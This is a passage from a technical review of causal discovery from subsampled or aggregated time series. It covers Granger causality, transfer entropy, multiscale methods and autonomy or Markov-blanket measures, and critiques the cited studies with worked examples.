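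Slow graphs estimated from real data contain errors, so often no fast graph fits them exactly. The solver looks for the fast graph with the smallest total penalty. Each mismatch with the estimated slow graph adds a penalty, which is larger if the data strongly support the link (or its absence). In tests with six variables, 200 readings and m = 2, penalties based on Bayesian probabilities gave more accurate graphs than equal penalties. But the search is much harder than with a perfect slow graph. Even with 1,000 readings, the solver found the best solution only for systems of up to 12 variables.

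Two-headed links are useful here, though they are harder to detect than arrows. If the slow graph has none and m is at least 2, each variable in the fast graph has at most one outgoing arrow, counting any arrow to itself, so a variable with memory can't influence any other. In a system whose variables clearly have memory and influence each other, finding no two-headed links therefore suggests that m is 1 or that the test was too weak to detect them.

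Abavisani and colleagues rewrote RASL for the same kind of logical solver, which made it about a thousand times faster on six-variable graphs. Their version, sRASL, still doesn't require m as an input. It also adds constraints based on feedback groups, and these constraints save time when a graph contains several groups. sRASL solved a graph of 98 variables, arranged in 14 groups of seven, in about 20 minutes. When all 32 variables of a graph were in one group, no test at m = 4 finished within 24 hours.

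These tests started from the correct slow graph, so they measure speed rather than accuracy. With one error added to the slow graph, sRASL often still recovered the true fast graph, except at the higher values of m. The researchers tested m only up to 4, though they consider 20 a plausible upper limit for brain scans. With the neural delays of 10 to 50 milliseconds given earlier, a scan every 2 seconds would mean an m of 40 to 200. At those values, a typical feedback group is fully connected, and the slow graph reveals little about the links inside it.

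A 2025 version called RnR is designed for noisy brain data. Abavisani, Solovyeva and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Graph Recovery in Neuroimaging through Answer Set Programming*, apply it to the output of another causal discovery method. If that output has arrows in both directions between two variables, RnR adds a two-headed link and treats both arrows as uncertain. It also keeps the number of links close to that in real brain networks.

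RnR returns every near-best graph, about 50 per problem in tests on 300 random graphs with m from 2 to 4. Adding it to established methods improved their F1 score, which combines the share of reported links that are real with the share of real links found, by 12 per cent on average. But Abavisani and colleagues assume that someone can identify the best graph in the set, which is much harder when the true answer is unknown. Graphs with smaller penalties usually had fewer false links, but some with larger penalties were also accurate.

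Most causal discovery methods still ignore the sampling interval. Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Chronological Causal Discovery with Signal Processing* that both classical and recent methods are sensitive to the sampling rate and to how many past values the window includes. *CausalCompass* (2026) is a benchmark for testing methods when their assumptions fail. *P-stationary structural equation modeling* (2026) addresses the related problem of identifying causal effects from observations that are incomplete in time.

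### Using the shape of the noise

Graph searches discard the strengths of the links. These strengths can help narrow down the fast system, but they may not be enough to identify it if the system is linear with Gaussian noise. The two constructed systems below each have two variables and independent noise of variance 1.

| | Effect of each variable on itself | Effect on the other | GC at full rate, each way |
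|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.059 |
| System 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.315 |

At m = 2, both systems have self-coefficients of 0.40, cross-coefficients of 0.24, noise variances of 1.40 and a noise covariance of 0.24. No amount of data sampled at that rate can distinguish them, although the flow in system 2 is five times as strong. With three variables, systems that match in this way can also differ in which links exist.

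Non-Gaussian noise can distinguish the two systems. Suppose x occasionally receives a very large shock and y never does. A shock that arrives in a skipped step appears in the next readings of x and y in the ratio 3 to 1 in system 1 and 1 to 3 in system 2. With Gaussian noise, no such pattern stands out. If the noise in x and y has the same distribution, the two systems again produce the same slow data, because both ratios then occur in both systems.

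Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2015) generalized this idea in *Discovering Temporal Causal Relations from Subsampled Data*. They assume a stable first-order linear system, a known m, no unrecorded common causes, and independent, non-Gaussian noise terms whose distributions differ even after rescaling. The slow data then determine the whole matrix A, except that all the signs in any column may be reversed. The data also determine the signs if the noise is asymmetric or if each variable is known to have a positive effect on itself.

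The published proof covers fewer systems than the theorem. It assumes that multiplying by A always shortens a vector, which does not follow from stability and is false for one of the paper's example matrices. The theorem may still hold for systems that violate this assumption. *Identifiability and Estimation of Structural Vector Autoregressive Models* (Tank, Fox and Shojaie, 2017) states the stronger condition and extends the method to fast systems with same-step effects and to series recorded at different rates.

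Gong and colleagues tested their method on pairs of variables with random coefficients between −0.5 and 0.5. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in a coefficient estimated from 300 slow readings.

| Method | Heavy-tailed noise, m = 2 | Heavy-tailed noise, m = 3 | Two-peaked noise, m = 2 | Two-peaked noise, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Gaussian model | 0.018 | 0.026 | 0.049 | 0.073 |
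| Gaussian model | 0.085 | 0.093 | 0.088 | 0.090 |
| Interpolation, better of two methods | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

Filling in the missing values by interpolation was no better than guessing zero for every coefficient, which would give an error of 0.29. The non-Gaussian model was much better with heavy-tailed noise, but its advantage was small with two-peaked noise at m = 3. Cross-validation, which compares how well the model predicts held-out data with each candidate m, chose the correct m (2 or 3) in all 50 test series.

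The exact version of the method doesn't scale well. If each noise term is a mixture of two Gaussian distributions, the calculation covers 64 combinations for two variables at m = 3, and more than 10¹⁵ for ten variables at m = 5. A faster approximation avoids this growth, but with heavy-tailed noise at m = 2, it raised the error from 0.018 to 0.051.

Averages need a different model because each average mixes shocks from two successive blocks. Gong, Zhang and colleagues, in *Causal Discovery from Temporally Aggregated Time Series*, proved a similar result for averages with a known m. With 300 averages, the typical error was 0.011 at m = 2 and 0.027 at m = 3. On the same averages, the skip-sampling method had errors of 0.29 and 0.43, again no better than guessing zero.

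This casts doubt on a 2015 result on real data, in which the skip-sampling method chose m = 2 for daily temperature and ozone records, because the later paper describes those records as daily means.

When m, the number of fast steps in each average, is above about 6, Gong and colleagues recommend a simpler model in which averages affect each other within the same step. It estimates each link's coefficient divided by one minus the target's effect on itself, so it cannot recover how strongly each variable depends on its own past. In their demonstration, the true values were 0.5 and 2, and the estimates were 0.52 and −13.5 at m = 2 but 0.51 and 2.03 at m = 10.

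That demonstration is weak evidence because the example system has an eigenvalue of exactly 1, which violates the paper's stability condition. The value of m also has an upper limit, because the method needs non-Gaussian noise and long averages make the noise nearly Gaussian.

### Using later values as stand-ins

*Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series with Proxy Variables* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) addresses whether X acts on Z directly or only through Y, which was left unresolved for the chain at m = 3. The value of Y in the skipped step is missing, but if Y has memory, its next recorded value depends partly on the missing one and can serve as a proxy for it.

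In this constructed example, X takes three values and has no memory, while Y and Z are either on or off. Y keeps its state with probability 0.9. Z turns on with probability 0.8 if Y was on, and 0.2 if Y was off.

| Value of X | Y on in the skipped step (unrecorded) | Y on at the next reading | Z on at the next reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

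Plotted against each other, the last two columns fall on a straight line, because X affects both only through the unrecorded state of Y. If X also acted on Z directly and raised the middle value from 0.50 to 0.60, that point would no longer fall on the line. The test needs at least three values of X, since two points always lie on a line. A real analysis also needs stand-ins for every other variable that could carry the influence, including X itself if it has memory.

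Liu and colleagues claim that this test identifies the complete graph of which variables influence which, whatever the form of the equations, but only under demanding conditions. Every variable must have memory, the fast system must be first-order, the effects of different causal routes must not cancel out, and every relevant variable must be recorded. A small change in a source must produce only a small change in the target's distribution, and a "completeness" condition requires the source to vary enough to reveal differences in the target. The proof and the algorithm also assume that the graph has no feedback loops.

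The test can fail even when these conditions hold. Suppose Y equals X plus noise, the stand-in equals Y plus noise, and Z equals 0.1X + 0.1Y plus noise, where X and all the noise terms are independent Gaussian with variance 1. For a given value of X, the stand-in has mean X and variance 2, while Z has mean 0.2X and variance 1.01. Multiplying the stand-in by 0.2 and adding independent Gaussian noise of variance 0.93 gives exactly the distribution of Z for the same X. The test therefore finds no direct link, although X acts on Z directly. A positive result is more informative than a negative one, particularly when the data look linear and Gaussian.

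In simulations with five variables, m from 2 to 5 and 600 to 1,200 readings, the proxy method had a higher F1 score than four alternatives in every setting. Most of the simulated equations were non-linear. Among the alternatives, the two methods that ignore skipping slightly outperformed the two that allow for it, one of which was the 2015 non-Gaussian method. Correcting for skipping can therefore make results worse if the method's other assumptions are wrong. The proxy method's accuracy fell somewhat at larger m because the dependence between readings weakened.

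Liu and colleagues also applied the method to brain scans of 558 people, taken at the start of an Alzheimer's disease study and six months later. It traced the spread of tissue loss from the hippocampus, amygdala and temporal lobe to other regions, in an order that agrees with clinical studies. A method that ignores skipped time steps placed the source in the frontal lobe. The agreement with clinical studies is encouraging, but nobody knows the true causal graph, and the researchers acknowledge that their method can miss links when the dependence is weak.

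### Cancellation, hidden drivers and the wrong m

Suppose a record of two variables at m = 2 shows that both have memory and are correlated at zero lag, with no directed flow between them. This record could come from the earlier system whose link cancelled exactly, or from two variables that do not influence each other but share an unrecorded driver of independent shocks.

No fast graph of two variables produces this slow graph under the path rules, so an exact search returns nothing. A search with equal penalties returns a four-way tie, with one mismatch each:

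- no link between x and y
- a link from x to y
- a link from y to x
- a loop in which each variable acts only on the other.

An analyst who saw only the solver's first solution could report any of these. An empty result from the exact search is more useful because it indicates that the estimated graph or one of the assumptions is wrong.

The non-Gaussian methods can handle cancellation because they use the traces of skipped shocks as well as the arrows, but they don't solve the problem of unrecorded drivers. Butler and colleagues list the absence of such drivers as a standard assumption of causal discovery, though some methods relax it. Hyttinen and colleagues left the combination of skipping and unrecorded drivers to future work.

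A wrong m can reverse the inferred causal directions even when everything else is right. If an analyst records the three-variable loop at m = 2 but assumes m = 1, every arrow in the reported loop points the wrong way. Some systems also have no single correct m. When Gong and colleagues analysed hourly temperatures outdoors and near a kitchen boiler, the cross-validated fit kept improving up to m = 5, the largest value they tried. They concluded that a continuous process might describe these temperatures better.

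### When to report one graph, a set or no direction

The following rule combines these results. Before using it, the analyst should establish whether the readings are instantaneous values or averages, and list every plausible m given the system's known delays. The graph searches and the proxy method do not apply to averages.

1. **Report one graph** only if the same graph is the sole good fit for every plausible m and keeps appearing when the analysis uses different parts of the data. A search should return all near-best graphs so that the analyst can check this. For a non-Gaussian method, the prediction errors should also be clearly non-Gaussian, and the analyst should treat results for more than a few variables or an m above 3 as untested.
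2. **Report a set of graphs** if several fit. The most useful summary lists the arrows that appear in all of them, the arrows that appear in none and the arrows that remain open. For the chain with memory at m = 3, the arrows from X to Y and from Y to Z are certain, and the direct arrow from X to Z is open.
3. **Report no direction** for a link if the graphs that fit disagree about which way it runs, or if an unrecorded driver could plausibly explain it. The same applies if no graph fits exactly and the best ones tie, or if m is so large that only zero-lag correlation remains. The analyst can still report the correlation and say what faster recording or experiment would settle the direction.

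## Measuring flow at several timescales at once

An analyst with one finely sampled recording can calculate the flow between two processes at many slower timescales and plot it as a profile. The interval sweep described earlier does this by thinning the data. The methods below either change the timescale of a fitted model or change what the regression predicts. Researchers call several of these operations "multiscale", although they measure different things.

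### Four operations with one name

In the earlier system, y(t) = x(t−5) + e(t), the target repeats independent source values five steps late with added noise. The system's one-step GC is ln 2, or 0.69. The table shows the result of each operation.

| Operation | Question it answers | GC in this system |
|---|---|---|
| Predict h steps ahead | How far ahead does the source's past help? | 0.69 up to h = 5, then 0 |
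| Smooth, then skip sample (here, block averages) | What would a slower record show? | 0.69 for blocks of 5, 0.16 for blocks of 10 |
| Split GC by frequency | Which of the target's rhythms does the source contribute to? | 0.69 at every frequency |
| Omit one past lag of the source at a time | At which delay does the source act? | 0.69 at lag 5, 0 at the others |

The frequency row is the easiest to misread. *Dissecting Spectral Granger Causality through Partial Information Decomposition* (Faes, Mijatovic and colleagues, 2026) defines GC at each frequency as the logarithm of the ratio of the target's total power to the power from its own shocks. The average over all frequencies is the ordinary GC. In this system the source doubles the target's power at every frequency, so GC is the same at every frequency and doesn't reveal the five-step delay. Flow at low frequencies means that the source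 contributes to slow fluctuations in the target, which can happen with a short delay.

For a single pair of processes with zero one-step GC, only the second operation can create flow, as it did when averaging made the delayed copy appear to lead.

### Rescaling the model instead of the data

The usual way to study slower scales is to smooth the recording, downsample it and fit a new regression. This works badly because a recording of 500 values has only 50 left at scale 10, and the regression needs many lags to describe smoothed data.

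In *Multiscale Granger Causality*, Faes, Nollo and colleagues (2017) fit a model once, at the fine scale, and then work out how smoothing and thinning would change it. They write τ for the scale, the number of fine steps per slow step.

1. Fit a VAR with p lags to the original recording.
2. Choose a low-pass filter that removes fluctuations faster than one cycle per 2τ steps. It replaces each value with a weighted sum of the present and the last q values, using the same weights for every series and no later values.
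3. Apply the filter to the model. The coefficients on past values stay the same, but each smoothed value now also depends on the last q shocks.
4. Write the result as a state-space model whose state holds the last p values and the last q shocks.
5. Apply Solo's skip-sampling procedure to this model, with τ in place of m, to obtain GC.

The analyst repeats steps 2 to 5 for each scale. Only step 1 involves estimation, and it uses the scale with the most data, so the number of readings doesn't shrink as τ grows. However, any error in the fine model affects the whole profile.

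### How well it works in simulations

Faes and colleagues tested the method on a system in which the source depended on its own last value with a coefficient of 0.5 and influenced the target two steps later, also with a coefficient of 0.5. In 100 simulated recordings of 500 values, refitting the smoothed and thinned data gave strongly biased and highly variable estimates, while the new method followed the exact values closely. GC peaked at scale 2, matching the delay. In a two-way system with delays of two and seven steps, GC in each direction peaked at the scale matching its own delay.

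They attribute the shape of these profiles to skip sampling, since smoothing alone leaves GC unchanged. But smoothing can change GC when combined with skip sampling. In the one-way system, exact GC is 0.27 at the full rate and 0.28 after keeping every second value. Smoothing before skipping, with their type of filter and q = 6, raises the 0.28 to 0.40. The filter removes much of the target's independent noise but less of the slower influence from the source, so the source explains more of what is left.

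In the most useful simulation, a fast rhythm with a cycle of about 13 steps passed from the second series to the first, while slow fluctuations passed from the first to the second. With 1,000 values per recording, flow from the second series to the first peaked at scale 2, and flow the other way peaked at scales 4 and 8. A single GC value in each direction would have hidden this difference.

A profile can also contain false flow. Faes and colleagues chose their filter partly because simple averaging had produced false links in their earlier work, but a sharper filter can produce more false flow than averaging does. In the delayed-copy system, averaging pairs gives a spurious GC of 0.053 from the copy to the original. Their filter at scale 2 gives 0.245, against a real flow of 1.87. The copy in this example is exact, and adding noise to it would reduce the false flow.

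### Carbon dioxide and temperature

The same paper applied the method to 708 monthly values of global temperature and atmospheric carbon dioxide, from 1958 to 2017. GC was not significant in either direction at scale 1 but was significant in both above scale 10. The researchers interpret this as a possible positive feedback between warming and carbon dioxide.

The paper describes the scales as running from 1 to 100 years, but the whole record covers only 59 years. Each step is a month, so scale 100 is about eight years. Thinned to that scale, the record would contain only seven values, so the result depends almost entirely on the fitted model, which had 14 monthly lags.

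The significance test is a bigger problem for the feedback claim. It compared the data with artificial pairs of series that had no link. A significant result is therefore evidence of some link, but smoothing can make a one-way link look like feedback. A better test would simulate a one-way link, separately for each direction, apply the same filter and check how much reverse flow appears.

Faes and colleagues analyzed ice-core data from the last 800,000 years, resampled to one value every 730 years. Flow from temperature to carbon dioxide was highly significant and peaked at timescales of around 1,000 and 10,000 years. Flow from carbon dioxide to temperature was significant only at the shortest timescales. These are still centuries long, so the analysis can't rule out a fast response of temperature to carbon dioxide.

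### What two sources share

With two sources, the analyst may also want to know whether they provide the same information about the target. Partial information decomposition splits their joint TE into four parts: the information unique to the first source, the information unique to the second, the redundant information that either source provides, and the synergistic information available only from both together. Each source's own TE is its unique part plus the redundant part.

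This gives three equations for four unknowns, so the analyst must add a definition. Faes, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2017), in *Multiscale Information Decomposition*, define redundancy as the smaller of the two individual TEs. They compute every part at each scale with the same state-space method. The results are exact only for Gaussian processes.

The measured amounts of redundancy and synergy depend heavily on how the two are defined, as a small constructed example shows. Two independent sources each affect the target one step later, y(t) = x₁(t−1) + x₂(t−1) + e(t), and all three noise terms have variance 1. Each source has a TE of 0.203 nats, and their joint TE is 0.549 nats. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (2026) discusses an alternative definition, Hi-Fi, under which redundancy and synergy cannot both be non-zero.

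| Part (nats) | Smaller-TE definition | Hi-Fi |
|---|---|---|
| Unique to x₁ | 0 | 0.203 |
| Unique to x₂ | 0 | 0.203 |
| Redundant | 0.203 | 0 |
| Synergistic | 0.347 | 0.144 |

The first definition yields redundancy even between sources that have nothing in common, and the weaker source's unique information is always zero. Synergy minus redundancy is 0.144 under both definitions, so this difference is safer to report.

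Faes and colleagues constructed a system in which the balance between redundancy and synergy changes with timescale. A driver with a cycle of 10 steps influences two sources that each have a cycle of 40 steps, and the target follows the average of the two sources. At short scales the shared driver dominates, and redundancy exceeds synergy. At long scales the filter removes the driver's fast rhythm, leaving mostly the sources' separate slow fluctuations, and synergy exceeds redundancy.

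They also analysed eight seizures in one patient with epilepsy, using two neighbouring depth electrodes as sources and 64 electrodes on the cortex as targets. TE from both sources rose during seizures, but unique information rose for only one of them. They suggest that this electrode is closest to where the seizures start. Since the definition gives the weaker source no unique information, this result mainly shows that one electrode was consistently the stronger predictor.

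### Heartbeat, breathing and blood pressure

*Multiscale Information Decomposition Dissects Control Mechanisms of Heart Rate Variability at Rest* (Krohova, Faes and colleagues, 2019) applied the decomposition to data from 78 young volunteers, with the time between heartbeats as the target and breathing and blood pressure as the sources. The study used 300 beats from each phase of the experiment and compared scale 1 with a slower scale that removed rhythms at breathing frequency.

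The data had one value per beat, so the number of beats in the slower scale depended on heart rate. It was typically 4 when the volunteers lay at rest and 5 when a tilting table raised them, which makes the heart beat faster. A fixed scale of 4 beats would have covered less time when they were tilted.

At rest, blood pressure provided more unique information at the slower scale than at scale 1, and breathing provided less (both p < 0.001). This fits the physiology, because blood pressure affects the heart mainly through slower rhythms. During tilt, the average balance shifted from redundancy at scale 1 to synergy at scales 3 to 5. But at the slower scale chosen for each person, the difference between redundancy and synergy was not significant (p = 0.79), so the evidence that synergy dominates is weak.

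Heart rhythms also have long memory, which a VAR with a few lags misses. *Multiscale Partial Information Decomposition of Dynamic Processes with Short and Long-range correlations* (Pinto, Pernice and colleagues, 2022) models this memory by giving each series slowly fading weights on its last 50 values. In the paper's simulations, stronger long memory in one source reduced the flow and favoured synergy, while stronger long memory in the target increased the flow at long scales and favoured redundancy.

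They applied the model to 59 people from a similar experiment. During mental arithmetic, TE from blood pressure to heartbeat rose at middle scales, whereas Krohova and colleagues had found lower joint TE at scales 6 to 10 during the same task. The two studies differ in their participants, recording lengths and the quantities they computed, so long memory may not explain the different results. Still, an analyst studying long scales should try a model that includes long memory.

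### Changing the horizon or the lag

In *Inferring the temporal structure of directed functional connectivity in neural systems*, Barnett and Seth (2019) do not change the recording interval and offer three other measures, all conditioned on the remaining variables' pasts.

Multi-step GC is GC at a horizon of h steps, as in their earlier delay model, now calculated from a fitted VAR or state-space model. Let Bₖ be the matrix of effects that a shock has k steps later, with B₀ the identity matrix. The error covariance of the full prediction is then

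Σ + B₁ΣB₁ᵀ + … + Bₕ₋₁ΣBₕ₋₁ᵀ.

The same formula, applied to a model without the source, gives the other error variance.

Infinite-future GC, which Barnett and Seth call "full-future", measures how much the source's past helps predict the target's whole future. They propose it as a summary of total flow because one-step GC depends so much on the sampling rate. They have not proved that it always settles at a finite value, though it did in extensive simulations.

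The measure also increases with delay, so a larger value can mean a longer delay rather than stronger coupling. In the five-step system, five source values have yet to reach the target, and each contributes ln 2, for a total of 3.47. With a ten-step delay and the same coupling, the total would be 6.93.

Single-lag GC removes one past value of the source and keeps all the others. In a simulated system of five variables with delays from 4 to 20 steps, Barnett and Seth used 1,000 values to test all 400 combinations of source, target and lag, and correctly identified every link and its delay. The test was favourable because each link had a single delay and they knew the right number of lags.

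Real signals are often smoother, and then neighbouring lags can partly replace the omitted one. If the source in the five-step system depends on its own previous value with a coefficient of 0.8, ordinary GC is 0.86 but single-lag GC at the true delay is 0.48. Barnett and Seth therefore suggest using single-lag GC to test for a link at a given lag rather than to measure its strength.

### Newer variants

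*Multiscale Granger causality analysis by à trous wavelet transform* (Stramaglia, Bassez and colleagues, 2017) splits only the source into components at different timescales and tests whether each component helps predict the original target. This avoids thinning the target, whose missing values caused false flow in the earlier examples.

In their 2026 paper on spectral GC, Faes and colleagues decompose the flow separately at each frequency, taking the smaller of the two sources' GCs as the redundant part. They then average over all frequencies or a chosen band. If one source contributes only to slow rhythms and the other only to fast ones, the redundancy is zero. The 2017 definition would count all of the weaker source's flow as redundant.

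*Directed Brain--Body Graphs Across Timescales* addresses signals recorded at different rates, which the state-space method must first put on a common grid. The paper's method predicts each target signal in steps of 20 milliseconds, 200 milliseconds or 2 seconds, depending on how fast the target's sensor is. As inputs, it averages the other signals' past readings over windows that are short for the recent past and longer further back.

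On 64 simulated recordings of seven signals, this method found 92 per cent of the true links, with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. The 2017 state-space method found 68 per cent, with a false-positive rate of 4 per cent. Interpolating every signal onto a common grid of 50 samples per second made the new method report one link backwards in every recording. The researchers designed some of the simulations to expose problems with common grids, so the gap may be smaller on other data.

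### Delays shorter than the recording interval

A profile starts at the interval of the original recording, and none of these methods can extend it to faster scales. For example, the two earlier systems that produced identical records at m = 2 would have identical profiles from those records, even though their flows at the full rate are very different. Multi-step and single-lag GC have the same limit, because their shortest horizon or lag is one recorded step.

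The longest fitted lag also limits how reliable a profile is at slow timescales. A model with 14 monthly lags can predict what happens over eight years only by assuming that short-term relations fully determine long-term ones. An analyst should therefore mark the recording interval and the longest fitted lag on the plot, and compare the results at longer timescales with those from a model that includes older values.

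## Testing whether autonomy and boundary verdicts survive a change of timescale

Some researchers use directed flow to draw the boundary of a system, such as a cell, an ant colony or a group of species, or to decide how far it determines its own future. If nothing outside the system improves the prediction of its next state, they call it closed or autonomous. Slow recording alone can produce this verdict. In the earlier example where the two routes cancelled, x would count as closed at every even m.

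### From directed flow to a verdict

Let S be the state of the system and E the state of its environment. Seth introduced G-autonomy in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010) and tested it on simulated predation, where it rose as the agents adapted. Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010), in *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance*, give the formula, which measures how much the system's own past adds to the environment's:

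G-autonomy = ln[error variance from E's past alone / error variance from both pasts].

For a system of several variables, determinants of the error covariance matrices replace the variances. The autonomy verdict depends on how the variables are grouped. If a second variable duplicates an autonomous one, neither is autonomous given the other, but the pair is still autonomous.

Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues use mutual information instead in *Autonomy* (2008). I(P; Q | R) is the information Q gives about P once R is known. They condition on the environment's history if the system can't influence its environment, and leave the environment out if the system fully controls it.

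Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, turn these ideas into measures of biological individuality:

A* = I(S(n+1); S(n)), organismal individuality

Aₑ = I(S(n+1); S(n) | E(n)), colonial individuality

nC = I(S(n+1); E(n) | S(n)), environmental determination

NTIC = A* − Aₑ, environmental coding.

They write Aₑ as A; the subscript here avoids confusion with the coefficient matrix A. The system is informationally closed if nC is zero. A* + nC is the total information that the present states of the system and environment provide about the system's next state.

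A* also counts memory that comes from the environment as the system's own. In a model by Krakauer and colleagues, system and environment are each +1 or −1. Suppose the system copies the environment's last value with 98 per cent reliability and has no memory of its own. With a random environment, their equations give an nC of 0.60 nats and an A* of zero. If the environment instead repeats its own last value with 98 per cent reliability, nC falls to 0.11 and A* rises to 0.49. The system follows the same rule and Aₑ is zero in both cases. Recording a continuous environment more often has a similar effect, because its successive values become more alike.

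Barnett and Seth (2021), in *Dynamical independence*, ask a different question: whether a large-scale variable Y, such as the centre of a flock, follows its own laws. Y is dynamically independent of the detailed state X if

T(X→Y | E) = H(Y(t) | past Y, past E) − H(Y(t) | past X, past Y, past E) = 0.

This is a conditional transfer entropy from the parts to the whole. It takes the boundary between system and environment as given, so it tests a level of description rather than that boundary.

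A Markov blanket is a set of boundary variables that separates inside from outside. The term is central to the free-energy principle, a theory by Karl Friston and colleagues of how living systems persist. In the static version, inside and outside are independent at any moment once the boundary's state is known. A version based on dynamics requires that no flow bypass the boundary:

I(inside(n+1); outside(n) | inside(n), boundary(n)) = 0,

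and the same with inside and outside exchanged. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) is one attempt to find blankets in changing systems.

All the dynamic formulas depend on the length of a time step. Barnett and Seth concentrate on discrete time, as do Barrett and colleagues, who note that their analysis could extend to continuous time. Krakauer and colleagues are the most explicit about timescale, calling its choice "instrumentally critical" because an analyst is unlikely to see the relevant regularities over very short or very long scales.

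### A boundary that appears to leak

In this constructed example, an outside variable o influences a boundary b, which influences an inside variable i:

o(t) = 0.5o(t−1) + ε₁(t)

b(t) = 0.5b(t−1) + 0.5o(t−1) + ε₂(t)

i(t) = 0.5i(t−1) + 0.5b(t−1) + ε₃(t).

The noise terms are independent, with variance 1. At the full sampling rate, the boundary shields the inside perfectly. The table shows the results under skip sampling.

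| m | Direct coefficient, outside to inside | GC, outside to inside, given boundary | Direct coefficient, boundary to inside | GC, boundary to inside, given outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.050 | 0.5 | 0.215 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.089 | 0.375 | 0.112 |
| 5 | 0.313 | 0.050 | 0.156 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 0.044 | 0.001 | 0.010 | < 0.001 |

At m = 2, the outside can affect the inside through the boundary value that sampling skips, so a direct link from outside to inside appears, as the path rule predicts. By m = 5, the outside predicts the inside better than the boundary does. At m = 10, almost no flow remains, and the boundary seems intact again.

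A test can miss the leak when the sample is small. At m = 2, a one-lag test at the 5 per cent level needs roughly 160 retained values for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. With 50 values, the test would miss it about two times in three, and the analyst might report that the boundary is sound.

By contrast, the static version of the blanket gives the same verdict at every m, because skip sampling doesn't change same-time correlations. But in this system that verdict doesn't quite match the wiring. All influence between inside and outside passes through the boundary, yet their partial correlation given the boundary is −0.025 rather than zero.

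Krakauer and colleagues suggest finding a boundary by enlarging the system one piece at a time. If nC falls and individuality rises, the new piece probably belongs to the system. Adding the boundary to the inside lowers nC from 0.183 to 0.135 nats at m = 1, and from 0.043 to 0.026 nats at m = 5. Comparing values within each rate therefore gives the same answer at both rates, but applying a fixed threshold would not, because the inside alone at m = 5 (0.043) looks more closed than the inside with its boundary at m = 1 (0.135).

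A* and Aₑ alone can't determine the boundary, because neither decreases as the system grows. Krakauer and colleagues say that identifying a precise boundary requires adding a penalty for size.

If the analyst can record faster, how quickly the leak shrinks as the sampling step Δ gets shorter shows whether it is real. In a continuous version of the chain without fixed delays, the outside needs two stages to reach the inside, so its effect over a short step is proportional to Δ². This effect adds variance proportional to Δ⁴, while the noise variance is proportional to Δ. GC for the false leak is therefore proportional to Δ³, while GC for a direct link is proportional to Δ. Halving a short step cuts GC by a factor of about eight for a false leak and about two for a real one.

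### Faster recording makes a system look more autonomous

Very short steps cause the opposite problem. Take a noisy signal whose memory decays with a time constant τ (an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process). Its self-information is

A* = −½ ln(1 − e^(−2Δ/τ)).

With τ = 5 ms, A* is 0.55 nats at a step of 1 ms and 1.62 nats at 0.1 ms. Each further tenfold cut in the step adds about 1.15 nats, without limit, because successive values become almost identical. Inflow from the environment shrinks as the step gets shorter. At a TE rate of 1/48 nat per ms, as in Barnett and Seth's delay model, it falls from about 0.021 nats in a 1 ms step to 0.002 in a 0.1 ms step.

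The next table gives exact values for that model with the delay removed. The system is x, with a decay time of 5 ms, and the environment is y, with a decay time of 6 ms and a coupling of 1/8 per ms.

| Step (ms) | A* (nats) | nC (nats) | Environment's share, nC/(A* + nC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.731 | 0.0020 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.649 | 0.0171 | 3% |
| 5 | 0.113 | 0.0345 | 23% |
| 10 | 0.021 | 0.0182 | 47% |
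| 20 | 0.0008 | 0.0018 | 70% |

Without either making a calculation error, one laboratory could call this system almost wholly self-determined while another, recording every 20 ms, called it mostly driven from outside.

The measures of autonomy largely reflect memory. Summarizing earlier work on autonomy, Bertschinger (2009) reports in *Autonomy* that the two are closely related. At a 1 ms step, a signal with a 50 ms memory has an A* of 1.62 nats, compared with 0.55 nats for one with a 5 ms memory, even if neither receives any input. Ranking systems by A* can therefore amount to ranking them by how slowly they change.

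This is a problem for Krakauer and colleagues, who expect the algorithm that identifies individuals to help identify the right timescale too. If the algorithm selects the step that maximizes A*, it will always select the shortest step available for a signal like this one.

In *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025) applied the measures to simulated ecosystems. They ran 10,000 simulations at each mutation rate and divided A* by the number of species in the group. At low mutation rates, groups of three to nine species scored higher than single species. Near the rate at which stable populations disappear, single species scored highest.

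These results use a step of one generation, defined as the average number of updates it takes for everything currently alive to die. A smaller population therefore has fewer updates per generation. Population fell as the mutation rate rose, so although the step is biologically sensible, its length in updates changed with the mutation rate, the quantity under study. Rajpal and colleagues leave comparisons across timescales to future work. Recalculating the scores over two, five and ten generations would show whether groups still outperform single species.

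Very long time steps can also make a system look closed, because nothing predicts its next recorded value. Barnett and Seth note that a dynamically independent process need not predict itself well, or at all. *Software in the natural world* (2024) also warns that pure noise can satisfy dynamical independence without any underlying causal structure.

In the copying system with source memory, the target could be mistaken for closed at m = 10, where nearly all the remaining dependence is zero-lag correlation. Barnett and Seth define a "strong" GC that adds the instantaneous term to ordinary GC, but they consider it unsatisfactory for establishing direction. For a claim that two systems are separate, however, any remaining dependence matters, regardless of direction.

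### Which verdicts survive

A verdict of closure survives skip sampling, even in non-linear systems, if nC is zero and the system and environment together are first-order, meaning that their joint present contains everything relevant from their past.

1. The system's next state then depends on its present state but not on the environment's.
2. The same applies to the following step, whatever the environment did in between.
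3. The system's state two steps ahead therefore depends only on its present state, and repeating the argument covers any m.

In an earlier version of their paper, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) proved that closure of this kind implies sufficiency, which means that older states of the system add nothing once its present state is known. So the earlier warning about skipped values also applies here, and skip sampling may create a false inflow if older values of the system improve its prediction.

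In the late-copying system, x looks closed at the full rate if the analyst uses x's whole past. But nC, which uses only the present state, is 0.32 nats because y contains information about x's previous value. The joint process isn't first-order, so the proof doesn't rule out the false flow found earlier at m = 2.

Dynamical independence can fail for the same reason. As a constructed example, let

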